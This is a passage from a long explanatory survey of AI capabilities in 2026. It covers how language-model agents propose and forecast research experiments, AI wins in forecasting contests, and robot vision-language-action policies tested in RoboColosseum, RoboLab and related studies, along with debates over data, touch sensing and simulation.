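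Three models audited the results, and two others checked for earlier work. Together they judged 194 of the 415 proposed experiments to be sound, valuable and new. About three in five proposals from the four larger models met this standard, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models.

Many of the proposals were fairly obvious, though. Each model listed natural follow-ups after reading only the paper, and 44 percent of all the experiments matched an item on one of these lists. Only 73 of the 194 good experiments went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were the least predictable. Reviewers judged that 42 of each model's 70 experiments were non-obvious and went beyond the paper, although not all of these were sound and valuable.

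The models were less good at choosing among their own ideas. An agent's first choice matched the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke did not show that this choice was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. Agents may tend to write their best idea first, in which case ranking the ideas later adds little. The study covered only seven papers, so it could also have missed a modest advantage from ranking.

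The agents' forecasts were better than a base rate, which ignores the differences between experiments. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the proposals, forecast about as well, so the time the agents spent reading code and searching the literature did not measurably improve their forecasts.

Success by an agent's own standard is also a poor guide to whether an experiment was useful. In one case, four experiments tested nearly the same idea, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three agents had set the threshold for success at 5 percentage points and met it, while the fourth had set it at 8 and missed. An agent could look good at forecasting by picking easy thresholds.

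The biggest limitation is that all the raters were language models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed experiments, carried them out, checked whether they were new and audited the results. The auditors did not know which model had proposed each experiment, but models may share a taste in experiments that human scientists would not consider good. The paper cites studies in which automated judges matched experts' preferences only partly, or little better than chance. The count of 194 good experiments is therefore an estimate that human experts still need to check. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so a careless ranking had no consequences for them.

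The best models often had good ideas, including some that were not obvious, so it is too simple to say that AI agents lack research judgment. But it is still unproven that they can tell which of their ideas deserve the time and money.

### Forecasting against people

AI systems have done much better against people in forecasting contests. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) describes a study by Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan and two colleagues. They had language models compare 30 technology projects that were raising money on a crowdfunding site, two at a time, and predict which would raise more. The projects started after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read about the results.

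The models made 870 comparisons, covering every pair of projects in both orders. Predictions also came from 346 managers and three investors with business training. At best, the humans picked the right project in about three of five pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in nearly four of five. Combined human and AI predictions were worse than the AI's alone.

Csaszar says strategy had seemed different from trading stocks by computer because strategy is all about words. The result weakens that distinction. It is also relevant to combining knowledge from several fields, one of the five abilities that make up judgment, because a forecaster has to consider the technology, the price and the likely buyers together. Models with more expert knowledge tended to predict better. But the study covered only one kind of venture on one kind of site, and Csaszar doesn't claim that AI has overtaken people at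 strategy in general.

An AI system also won the Metaculus Cup in 2026. In this public tournament, people and programs give probabilities for questions about current events, and the organizers score them by how much probability they gave to what happened. A program can follow every question and update its forecasts without getting tired. This advantage is useful in practice, but it makes the win weaker evidence that the program understands any single question better than the best human forecasters do.

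In both contests, somebody else had written a clear question, listed the possible answers and decided how to score them, so the forecaster only had to predict. An investor would also have to find the projects, decide how much risk she can bear and notice if the founders' real problem is one that nobody has asked about. Knowing which project will raise more money doesn't tell her whether either is worth backing. Agrawal and his fellow economists drew this distinction between prediction and judgment.

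A task with a clear score can still be hard. HiL-Bench has exact answers too, but the models of early 2026 did badly on it because nobody told them what to look for. Once there was a score, though, developers could train for it, and the best published result nearly tripled between June and October. So far, developers have no comparable score for open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because experts needed days to grade each one properly.

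## What general-purpose robots can do in unfamiliar places

An AI agent on a computer gets most of its information as text and can usually undo a mistake. A robot in someone's kitchen has to locate things from camera images, and knocking over a glass creates a second problem. Even simple chores require some judgment, such as working out what "clean the table" means for a particular table, or trying again when something slips.

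### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Roboticists call any program that chooses a robot's actions a policy, and a VLA is a policy meant for many tasks. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) describes a typical setup for a simulated one-armed robot, which repeats four steps.

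1. Two cameras, one fixed and one on the robot's wrist, each take a picture. The robot's sensors add 15 numbers: the positions and speeds of its seven joints and the width of the gripper's opening.
2. A vision-language network, which already has a great deal of training on pictures and text, turns the pictures and an instruction such as "grasp the mug" into lists of numbers.
3. A second network, the action expert, uses those numbers to produce the next 32 small movements of the arm.
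4. The robot carries out the first eight movements, at 20 per second, and then the cameras take new pictures.

The model therefore plans 1.6 seconds ahead but gets new pictures after 0.4 seconds, so it can change course if the mug has moved.

The vision-language network may already connect the word "mug" with pictures of mugs, but text and pictures from the web don't contain the joint movements needed to lift one. The action expert learns these mainly from demonstrations. A person operates the robot remotely, for example with a second arm that the robot copies or a virtual-reality headset, while a computer records the pictures and movements. Training then works as it did for the medical risk score, except that the input x is the pictures and the instruction, and the right answer y is what the operator did next.

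Often there are several good answers. Suppose a bottle stands in front of the mug, and half of the operators reach around it on the left and half on the right. The prediction with the smallest average squared error lies in the middle, so the arm would hit the bottle. Many action experts avoid this by turning random noise into a movement, as image generators turn noise into a picture. In one version of this method, flow matching, training mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ε in a random proportion t, and the network v learns the direction from the noise to the movement:

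mixture = t · a + (1 − t) · ε

loss = ‖ v(mixture, t, pictures, instruction) − (a − ε) ‖²

In use, the network starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps. Depending on the noise, the resulting path goes left or right of the bottle, but rarely through it.

The loss measures only how closely the network matches the operator's actions, not whether the robot grasps the mug. A small error also changes what the robot sees next, so it can drift into situations that no demonstration covers.

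### Trials at 124 sites

A large experiment has come fairly close to Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in a random kitchen, though with simpler tasks. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared robot policies in 5,699 paired trials at 124 sites between September 17 and October 28, 2026. The project's locations include homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. An earlier project, RoboArena, made 612 such comparisons with a single type of robot.

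In this part of the study, called the Open Track, an operator makes up a task from whatever objects are available and writes an instruction. Two systems then attempt it, one after the other, from the same starting arrangement. Without knowing which systems they are, the operator records which did better, how far each one got, and how hard the task seemed on a scale from 1 to 10.

The study included five VLAs and three frontier models. None had been trained for the particular task, but the VLAs had learned from many recordings of the same type of robot. Most of the reported comparisons involve three types of robot: a cheap single arm called SO-101, a research-grade arm called Franka, and a two-armed robot called Bimanual-YAM.

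The researchers sorted the tasks into six categories: moving objects, arranging them, opening and closing things, turning objects, handling cloth, and using tools or controls. No system succeeded in more than 13 percent of its attempts in any category. MolmoAct2, the VLA that did best in direct comparisons, succeeded 6 to 13 percent of the time, depending on the category.

Each category mixes easy and hard tasks, and success depended heavily on difficulty. The systems succeeded in 30.7 percent of attempts at tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 for difficulty, but in only 0.4 percent of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. Average progress, the share of a task's steps that a robot completes, fell from 56.6 to 3.5 percent, so the robots usually failed near the beginning of the hardest tasks.

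The operators seem to have entered the difficulty ratings together with the results. Watching two robots fail may have made a task seem harder, which would exaggerate the drop. But this can't explain the low overall success rates, which don't depend on the ratings.

Raw success rates would favor a system that happened to get easy tasks, so the researchers estimate an ability for each system and a difficulty for each task. The chance of success depends on the difference between the two, by the same formula that reward models apply to the scores of two answers. The leaderboard multiplies ability by about 174, so a lead of 100 points means 1.8 times the odds of success. A system can therefore have a clear lead on this leaderboard and still fail most of the time. If one system has a 10 percent chance at some task, a system 100 points ahead has a chance of about 16 percent.

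To check the rankings, the researchers repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems in each. For the Franka and the two-armed robot, about 85 percent of pairs of systems ranked in the same order in both halves. For the SO-101, only 59 percent did, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, so its ranking is unreliable.

The Open Track has no human baseline. The fair comparison would be a person steering the same arm by remote control with only the camera images, and even a careful person would fail at some of these tasks. Without that comparison, the results can't show how many failures come from the policy and how many from a clumsy gripper or a badly placed camera.

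### After 100 demonstrations in the same place

The second part of the study, the Fine-tune Track, measured how well the five VLAs learn a specific task. The researchers chose five tasks for each of four robots, such as stacking bowls, closing a laptop and taking a bowl out of a microwave. They recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, fine-tuned each VLA on them and gave it 25 attempts. The table shows the average success rates.

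| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | Two-armed robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

With the best policy, success was about 10 percent without the 100 demonstrations and 84 or 94 percent with them, which suggests that practice on the task makes a big difference. The comparison can't show how big, because the two tracks used different tasks, and those in the Fine-tune Track may have been easier. The policies also started from different versions of their weights.

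The researchers also recorded the demonstrations at the test site, with the same robot. The high scores therefore measure how well a policy works in a place where people have already shown it what to do, not how well it would work elsewhere, even nearby. The same limit applied to the results of Epic's newer sepsis model.

The demonstrations also removed most of the need for judgment. Two of the two-armed robot's tasks had the same instruction, "Clean the table," but one meant sweeping two tissues into a dustpan and the other meant putting a spoon, a fork, a cup and its lid on a tray. A person would work out which was meant by looking at the table, whereas the policies had been fine-tuned on 100 recordings of the intended task.

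This is good enough for some users. The arm tasks had time limits of 20 to 90 seconds, so 100 demonstrations would take at most two and a half hours of robot movement, plus the time to reset the scene. A factory that repeats one task all day could easily set aside that much time, but a family with hundreds of small chores could not do so for each one.

A model's success in learning one task was also a poor predictor of its success in learning another. On the Franka, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer far enough but succeeded with the marker in 22 of 25 attempts. Language models show the same uneven performance across tasks.

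The policies also failed at different points in the same task. When G0.5 had to close a laptop, it always touched the lid and began to lower it, but in 24 of 25 attempts the lid didn't get halfway closed. MolmoAct2 nearly closed the lid 24 times but closed it fully only seven times. A person who left a small gap would notice it and press again.

Results in the Open Track hardly predicted results after fine-tuning. On the Franka, π0.5 was the worst of the five VLAs in the Open Track and the best after fine-tuning. Five policies are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, but a buyer shouldn't assume that the policy that works best out of the box will also work best after fine-tuning.

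The fourth robot was a Unitree G1, a walking humanoid. Its tasks included putting a plate in a dish rack and loading a washing machine in real homes in Malaysia. None of the 625 attempts succeeded. Average progress was between 13 and 23 percent, and even these figures overstate what the policies could do. The first of the plate task's five steps was to walk forward, so a robot that walked to the counter and did nothing else would score 20 percent.

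People completed the same tasks with this robot by remote control when they recorded the demonstrations, though with help from a separate program that controlled its whole body. The robot's body therefore can't fully explain the policies' failures. Something about walking and handling objects together was too hard for the policies to learn from 100 examples.

### Language models in control of a robot

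The three frontier models in the Open Track were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. Nguyen and colleagues used them without fine-tuning or demonstrations. At each step, the model received the current camera images, the joint positions, the instruction and a general description of the robot. It could then name new joint positions, declare the task complete, or give up. With each movement, it also had to write a sentence or two about what the images showed and why it chose that movement. A separate program checked the movement for safety and turned it into a smooth path.

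These models did surprisingly well. In 901 trials that paired a frontier model with a VLA, the frontier model made more progress in 394, the VLA made more in 265, and they tied in 242. The frontier models won 60 percent of the trials that weren't ties. On average, Claude made 12.1 percentage points more progress than its VLA opponents and Astra made 11.0 points more, but Grok made 7.5 points less. In the ranking by success, Astra came first on the Franka and Claude came first on the other two robots, though the ranking for one of them, the SO-101, is unreliable.

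This is some of the best evidence so far for the third view, that broad training leads to general competence. The VLAs had learned from many recordings of these same robots, while the frontier models are trained mainly on other data, though their developers may have included some robot data. If physical skill depended entirely on specialized practice, the frontier models should have lost badly.

But the frontier models were compared with all five VLAs, including the weak ones, so their average lead doesn't mean that they would beat the best one. Grok's result shows that being a large general model isn't enough. The frontier models also succeeded less than 13 percent of the time in every category, and the VLAs usually failed too.

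The frontier models also depended on their harness, as language models do in ARC-AGI-3. The instructions included the order of the joints, the position of the cameras, and advice to tilt the gripper because a level one can miss small objects on a table. This advice was general and didn't solve any particular task, but the model didn't have to discover it. The operators could probably also tell when a frontier model was in control, because the robot paused while the model was thinking. This could have influenced how they scored progress.

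Those pauses limit what such a controller can do. A frontier model could make at most 30 decisions per trial and take up to two minutes over each. The trial's limit counted the robot's control steps, not the time the model took to decide. The VLA loop described above would make 30 decisions in 12 seconds of movement. Waiting does no harm when the task is to put an apple in a bowl, but a robot has to react immediately when a cup starts to slide.

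A frontier model may be better at understanding the instruction, while a VLA is better at moving quickly and precisely. An obvious next step is to have the frontier model decide what to do and the VLA carry it out. The study tested them only as competitors, so we can't tell from it how well they would work together.

### What makes a policy fail

To find out what makes policies fail, researchers have to change one thing at a time, which is much easier in simulation. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) built 120 simulated tabletop tasks and tested five policies trained on real recordings from a Franka arm. The best, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0 percent of attempts overall. On the most complex tasks, it succeeded in 13.5 percent of attempts but earned 44 percent of the possible credit for partial progress.

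When the researchers made the instructions vaguer but kept the tasks the same, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0 to 15.3 percent. They argue that a truly general policy should do about equally well however people phrase a request. This goes a little too far, because a vague request such as "tidy up" may have several good answers. A person in doubt would ask, which is a basic part of good judgment, but the VLAs in these tests can't because they only output movement.

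Success also varied with what the instruction required. π0.5 succeeded 66 percent of the time on tasks that involved counting, but only 21 percent of the time on tasks that depended on spatial relations, such as which object is on the left. Extra objects on the table lowered success for most of the policies. Sometimes a robot picked up the wrong object first and still finished the task, an error that does not show up in a simple success rate.

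Some changes mattered much less. In two simple tasks, π0.5 succeeded in at least 90 percent of attempts under every kind of lighting, and new table textures and backgrounds had little effect. But its success rate fell from 95 to 62.5 percent when the objects could start up to 30 centimeters from their usual places, rather than up to 10. The rate was 60 percent when the researchers moved the wrist camera and 85 percent when they moved the external one.

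RoboLab's simulated tests ranked the four policies that also had RoboArena scores in the same order as RoboArena's real trials. This is encouraging evidence that the simulated results reflect real performance, though a random ordering of four policies would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching.

Emukpere and colleagues studied object position more closely. A simulated arm had to grasp one of five objects: an apple, an orange, a mug, a marker or a Rubik's cube. At first, each object always appeared in its own small area of the tabletop. The researchers then enlarged the areas, retraining the policy each time, until any object could be anywhere. The table shows results for SmolVLA, a small open VLA with 450 million weights.

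| Area in which each object could appear | Grasped the right object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| The whole table | 2% | 12% | 4% |

When the task used the whole table, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 brought no improvement. The program that produced the demonstrations succeeded at least 85 percent of the time, but it was given the exact position of every object. The arm could therefore do the task, and the hard part was using pictures and words to find the right place.

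In another test, SmolVLA was trained with each object in three of five areas, then tested with it in the other two, so only the combinations of object and area were new. Success fell from 44 percent to zero, and the arm ended up near the right object in only 2 percent of attempts. SmolVLA had apparently learned where each object tends to be rather than what it looks like, which is an example of shortcut learning.

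The researchers conclude that the policies have robust grasping skills but don't connect the instruction with the right object. That seems too generous about the grasping. SmolVLA grasped the object just 15 percent of the time when it was the only one on the table. Finding an object anywhere on the table was difficult even when the instruction wasn't needed to choose between objects.

With free placement, the larger π0.5 did only slightly better than SmolVLA, succeeding in 6 percent of attempts after 100,000 demonstrations. But the researchers trained only its action expert, not the rest of the network. Full fine-tuning, which RoboColosseum used, might have worked better.

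### Why the wording gets ignored

*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a VLA may ignore its instructions. One demonstration contains hundreds of pictures and movements but only one instruction. If the demonstrations in a certain kitchen always show someone reaching for the mug, the network can predict the movement from the picture alone. The instruction does nothing to lower the loss, so training doesn't push the network to use it.

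They describe the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(movement | picture, instruction) ∝ P(movement | picture) × P(instruction | picture, movement)

Suppose that, going by the picture alone, the arm will reach for the mug with a probability of 80 percent and for the apple with a probability of 20 percent. The instruction is "grasp the apple", and in the training data this sentence goes with 95 percent of movements toward the apple and 5 percent of those toward the mug. The probability of reaching for the apple should then rise to

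0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83%

For a policy that ignores the sentence, the second factor is the same for both movements, and the probability stays at 20 percent.

A set of simulated tasks called LIBERO-PRO tests this by modifying tasks from the standard LIBERO benchmark, on which π0.5 succeeds about 97 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of attempts when the instruction was changed to name a different object in the same scene, and in 8 to 38 percent when the instruction stayed the same but the objects swapped places.

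Their remedy is to train the action expert in two stages, first on pictures and movements without instructions, then with language added. In a separate pick-and-place test, this raised success with unfamiliar objects to 84 percent, from 56 percent when the same design was trained in one stage. On LIBERO-PRO, however, their best version still averaged only 27 percent. The researchers are promoting their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

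The pick-and-place test also shows that VLAs don't always ignore language. The layouts and instructions varied at random, so a policy that ignored the words would usually have failed. π0.5 succeeded with 70 percent of unfamiliar objects, and with 50 percent when the surroundings were unfamiliar too. The very low scores on LIBERO-PRO may therefore reflect the uniform data used for fine-tuning more than a general weakness of VLAs.

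Position also matters outside simulation. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, ran 2,331 trials on a real robot arm controlled by π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They fine-tuned π0 on three tasks, such as picking up a blue block, using demonstrations recorded in only two opposite quarters of the table. Its performance dropped most when the objects were in the other two quarters, about 15 centimeters away. Moving the main camera about 75 centimeters had a slightly smaller effect, and changing the height of the table by 2.5 centimeters had the smallest.

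These changes aren't equally large, so the order could be different if the table had moved further. But 15 centimeters is very little by household standards. When the researchers changed several things at once, the total loss was roughly the sum of the individual losses. A new home changes nearly everything at once, which may partly explain the low success rates in the Open Track.

### The household challenges

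In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set a list of household challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. Robots that could fold laundry had become popular, but Holson warned that folding suits current methods and doesn't show that a robot can do anything else. In the version IEEE Spectrum published, he says that learning from demonstrations is the method that currently works. His tasks were meant to require new abilities. They included opening a door with a round knob, putting a key in a lock, washing a greasy pan and turning a sock inside out.

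Robots completed nearly all of them within three months. In the follow-up, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson writes that this was about a year and three months sooner than he had expected. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he had thought home robots were 15 years away. His next list includes catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away and serving a fried egg. Catching the egg requires fast reactions, so a frontier model that pauses to reason between movements would probably be too slow.

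One of the teams was Physical Intelligence, the company that makes π0.5. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the company says it tried to solve as many of the tasks as possible just by fine-tuning its latest model, based on π0.6. It considers this a good test of general ability because somebody else chose the tasks. This is a better test than one using tasks the company picked itself, and the results suggest that Holson was wrong about how many new techniques his challenges would need.

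It still tests how easily a model learns a known task, like RoboColosseum's Fine-tune Track, because the engineers knew before training which chores the robot would face. Completing a challenge also shows that a robot can do the task, but doesn't show how often it would succeed in a stranger's kitchen with a different pan. The fast progress on Holson's list is therefore consistent with the low scores in the Open Track.

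Physical Intelligence has also gone beyond copying demonstrations. In the method behind its model π*0.6, announced in November 2025, an operator takes over when the robot makes a mistake and shows it how to recover. The robot then practices by itself, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy according to the results. Physical Intelligence says corrections alone aren't enough, because people can't always tell when to step in. The difficulty with practice is working out which action led to the result. A cup may fall because of a bad grip several seconds earlier.

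Another addition is memory, since a policy that receives only the current pictures has no record of whether it has already salted the soup. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a system with both short-term and long-term memory, which could help with the long tasks on which current policies do badly. The company says the system makes complex tasks of more than ten minutes possible.

RoboColosseum tested the 2025 model π0.5 but not its successors. It also left out Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models and GEN-1, which Generalist AI announced in 2026. Any of these may do better than the policies in the study. But the three strongest excuses for a poor result wouldn't apply to all five VLAs, because MolmoAct2, G0.5 and LingBot-VLA v2 were new in 2026 and had training data from the robots they controlled.

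## Why robots lag and whether they will catch up

In the RoboColosseum trials, robots mostly failed at everyday tasks they had not practiced. Roboticists blame a lack of data, bodies that can hardly feel what they touch, and learning methods that suit words better than movements. If robots lack data, more recordings should keep raising the success rate of the same robot with the same method. If the body is the problem, even a skilled person should fail when controlling the robot remotely using only its sensors. If the method is the problem, the success rate should level off as recordings accumulate, and a different method should do better with the same recordings.

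### How much experience robots have

Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet. Nobody had a similar stock of recordings for robots, so companies pay people to produce one, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025).

In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), UC Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train language models. By comparison, someone who steers a robot for eight hours produces eight hours of data.

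Companies have since found a faster way to collect data. Workers do ordinary jobs with handheld or wearable pincers that record images and movements, so no robot has to be present. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) reports 270,000 hours of such data. By April 2026 the company claimed to have more than half a million hours, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. The Chinese company Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

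| Data | Hours | Years without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text behind language models | about 880 million | 100,000 |
| Generalist AI, 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Generalist AI, 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| Xiaomi, 2026 | over 100,000 | 11 |

The largest robot collection is therefore still more than 1,000 times smaller than the text. But an hour of reading is hard to compare with an hour of folding shirts. A five-year-old has been awake for only about 25,000 hours and can pick up almost anything in a kitchen. Evolution gave the child a head start, but a shortage of hours still can't fully explain why robots lag.

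### What more data has achieved

Xiaomi's researchers tested whether more data helps. Their VLA first learned to predict how a handheld gripper would move, from camera images and a description of how the scene should change. It then learned, mostly from recordings of robots, to follow ordinary instructions. The researchers varied the amount of gripper data, up to 20,000 hours, and tried the resulting models on four chores, including tidying shoes and packing a bag. The places and objects were new to the models.

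| Gripper data | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

This is good evidence that a lack of data was holding the robots back. The researchers see no sign of saturation, although the gains are getting smaller. The last doubling of the data cut the failure rate by about a fifth, from 31 to 25 percent. If every further doubling did the same, reaching 99 percent success would take 15 more doublings, or about 650 million hours of data. This calculation extrapolates from a single doubling, so it isn't a forecast, and better models could change it. For example, doubling the size of the model raised success from 75 to 79 percent. But the calculation shows why reliability could require far more data than anyone has.

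The robot recordings included the same chores, so these tests measured how well the skills carried over to new surroundings, not to new tasks.

Generalist AI says robotics is "no longer limited by data". It cites a formula that predicts how the error in guessing the next movement falls as the data grow. But a smaller error doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes the job. According to company figures published in The Robot Report, Generalist's next model, GEN-1, succeeded 99 percent of the time on tasks where earlier models managed 64 percent, with only one hour of robot data for each result. If independent tests confirm these figures, training on broad data lets a robot master a chosen task with little additional robot data, though not necessarily handle one it hasn't practiced.

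More varied data may also do little to improve precision. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that generalizing widely and moving precisely are largely separate goals, each needing its own kind of data. A robot trained in a thousand kitchens might recognize any socket but still miss it by a few millimeters when inserting a plug. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robot manipulation research, adds that nobody is likely to collect data for every task.

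### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Brooks, who cofounded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that the companies are collecting the wrong data. Engineers carefully prepared the data behind machine learning's successes in speech recognition, image labeling and language, even though these systems seem to learn from raw data. Speech systems, for instance, split sound into frequency bands using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. People have recorded and transmitted sound, pictures and text for a long time, so they know which parts of the signal matter. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

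He then describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match from the table and took four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, with roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Some nerve endings detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks concludes that video alone can't teach dexterity, because it leaves out most of what the hand responds to.

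Robots have since done better than Brooks's argument might suggest. He cited Benjie Holson's household challenges as examples of the dexterity robots lack, and about three months later Physical Intelligence had completed most of them. But Understanding AI (2026) reports that the company's robots succeeded only 52 percent of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. The woman with numb fingertips was also slow and clumsy, but she eventually lit her match. The similarity is weak evidence because robots can be slow for other reasons, but it suggests that touch matters more for speed and reliability than for doing a task at all.

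Xiaomi's results also count against the strongest version of the argument. With the gripper data, success at tidying shoes, which involves a lot of contact, rose from zero to 75 percent, and the researchers mention cameras but no touch sensors. The recordings do include the gripper's exact movements, so they are richer than the plain video that Brooks mainly criticizes. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) cites a study in which more varied data, including first-person recordings of people, helped π0.5 generalize to new tasks and places.

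Engineers can also give robots a sense of touch. Some sensors can already detect contact with human skin, NDTV reported in June 2026. Making sensors durable is harder. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI progress, notes that some companies have packed thousands of tiny sensors into one robotic fingertip, but none of these sensors withstands heavy use. The wiring wears out too. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times. A joint that bends every two seconds for 16 hours a day would reach that number in less than two years.

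Having people steer a robot by remote control helps show whether its failures come from its body or its policy. In the RoboColosseum study, people steering the Unitree humanoid completed the chores at which every trained policy failed, so the body was good enough for those chores. But an operator who can't feel a match would probably fail to light it. A policy that only copies operators would then have no successful attempts to copy, though one that practices with reinforcement learning could in principle surpass them.

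### Does the recipe for language suit movement?

Some researchers think neither more data nor better hands will be enough. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article in which LeCun argues that the approaches that succeeded with language don't work for robots. He proposes a system that predicts abstract states of the world and plans with them. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, whose robots move bins, says it is fundamentally flawed to assume that more training data is the answer.

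The same article gives an example of how hard this is to judge. Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.7 nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without being trained to do so. The model seemed to be combining known skills in a new way. The company later found small amounts of relevant training data, which may explain the result.

Simulated kitchens allow a cleaner test because researchers know which tasks were in the training data. On the RoboCasa365 benchmark, Xiaomi's model succeeded at 80 percent of short tasks and 57 percent of longer tasks when it had trained on them, and at 32 percent of longer tasks that combined skills in new ways. The corresponding figures for π0.5 were 40, 7 and 1 percent.

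Both models are VLAs that learn by copying, so the basic approach has become much better at combining skills. Hurst's objection therefore seems too strong, though the two models differ in design as well as data. The newer model still fails at two thirds of the new combinations. On RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, Xiaomi's model successfully followed open-ended instructions in less than 4 percent of attempts.

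Most robots learn to go directly from current sensor readings to the next action. Brooks objects to this method because he thinks people follow a plan when they use their hands, adjusting it by touch as they go. A fair test of these ideas would train an ordinary VLA, LeCun's kind of system, and a planner of the kind Brooks describes on the same recordings, then compare them in unfamiliar places.

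### Why robots learned backflips first

Machines can win at Go but fail to pick up a wine glass, a contrast Goldberg calls Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that tasks people find hard, such as playing board games, are easy for machines, while things a small child does without thinking are hard for them. His explanation was that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is much more recent. People don't notice how hard the older skills are because the brain handles them automatically.

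Moravec's paradox explains why people misjudge robots, since a chore feels easy to us and a robot that fails at it seems stupid. But the paradox doesn't explain which physical skills machines will learn first. Running is a much older skill than using tools, so by Moravec's reasoning it should be at least as hard for a machine. Yet in 2026 a humanoid in Beijing ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds, well under the human world record, while Goldberg says in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* (2026) that humanoids still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables.

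Simulation explains the difference better. A robot needs a lot of practice to learn a backflip, and a computer can provide it by simulating thousands of robots at once. The program has to calculate how the robot's limbs move, and engineers know their lengths and weights. Brian Machado, head of the robot maker Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that "the floor doesn't do anything", so the program needs little more information about it than its height and friction.

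A bag of potato chips is hard to simulate. It bends where the fingers press, the air inside moves, the chips shift and break, and the next bag behaves slightly differently. A program that represents the bag's surface with 1,000 points has to track 3,000 coordinates and work out how each point pulls on its neighbors. Small errors in the simulation can lead the robot to learn a grip that fails on a real bag. Goldberg says simulation works fairly well for acrobatics but doesn't seem to work for useful tasks done with the hands.

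Even the acrobatics are less impressive than they look. Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at NVIDIA, describes a "blind gymnast" problem. A robot may flawlessly perform a routine it practiced in simulation until it meets a curb or a small child that the simulation didn't include. Engineers can add random obstacles to the simulation, but only the kinds they think of. This is another example of distribution shift, and running fast doesn't show that a robot has the judgment to cope with it.

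### The case for catching up

A model trained on video might reproduce a bag of chips even if ordinary simulation can't. Developers are building world models, which generate video of a scene that changes in response to a robot's actions. The self-driving companies Waymo and Wayve already use them to train cars for bizarre situations. These models struggle with anything outside their own training data, so people still have to record real situations. Brooks's objection also applies, because a video can show a bag slipping but doesn't record how much force would have held it.

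Robots at work could supply the missing recordings. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to build robots that customers will buy, then collecting data while they work. If 10,000 robots each recorded 16 hours a day, they would match Goldberg's 100,000 years in about 15 years, and a million robots would do it in two months. But manufacturers shipped only about 15,000 humanoids in 2025, and the research firm Counterpoint found that over 60 percent of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainment, research or data gathering. Many hours of similar dances would also be less useful than a few hours in unfamiliar kitchens.

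Falling prices make such fleets more plausible. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 to 166,400 yuan. But Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, still sees the relatively high cost of Agility's robots as a hurdle to widespread use.

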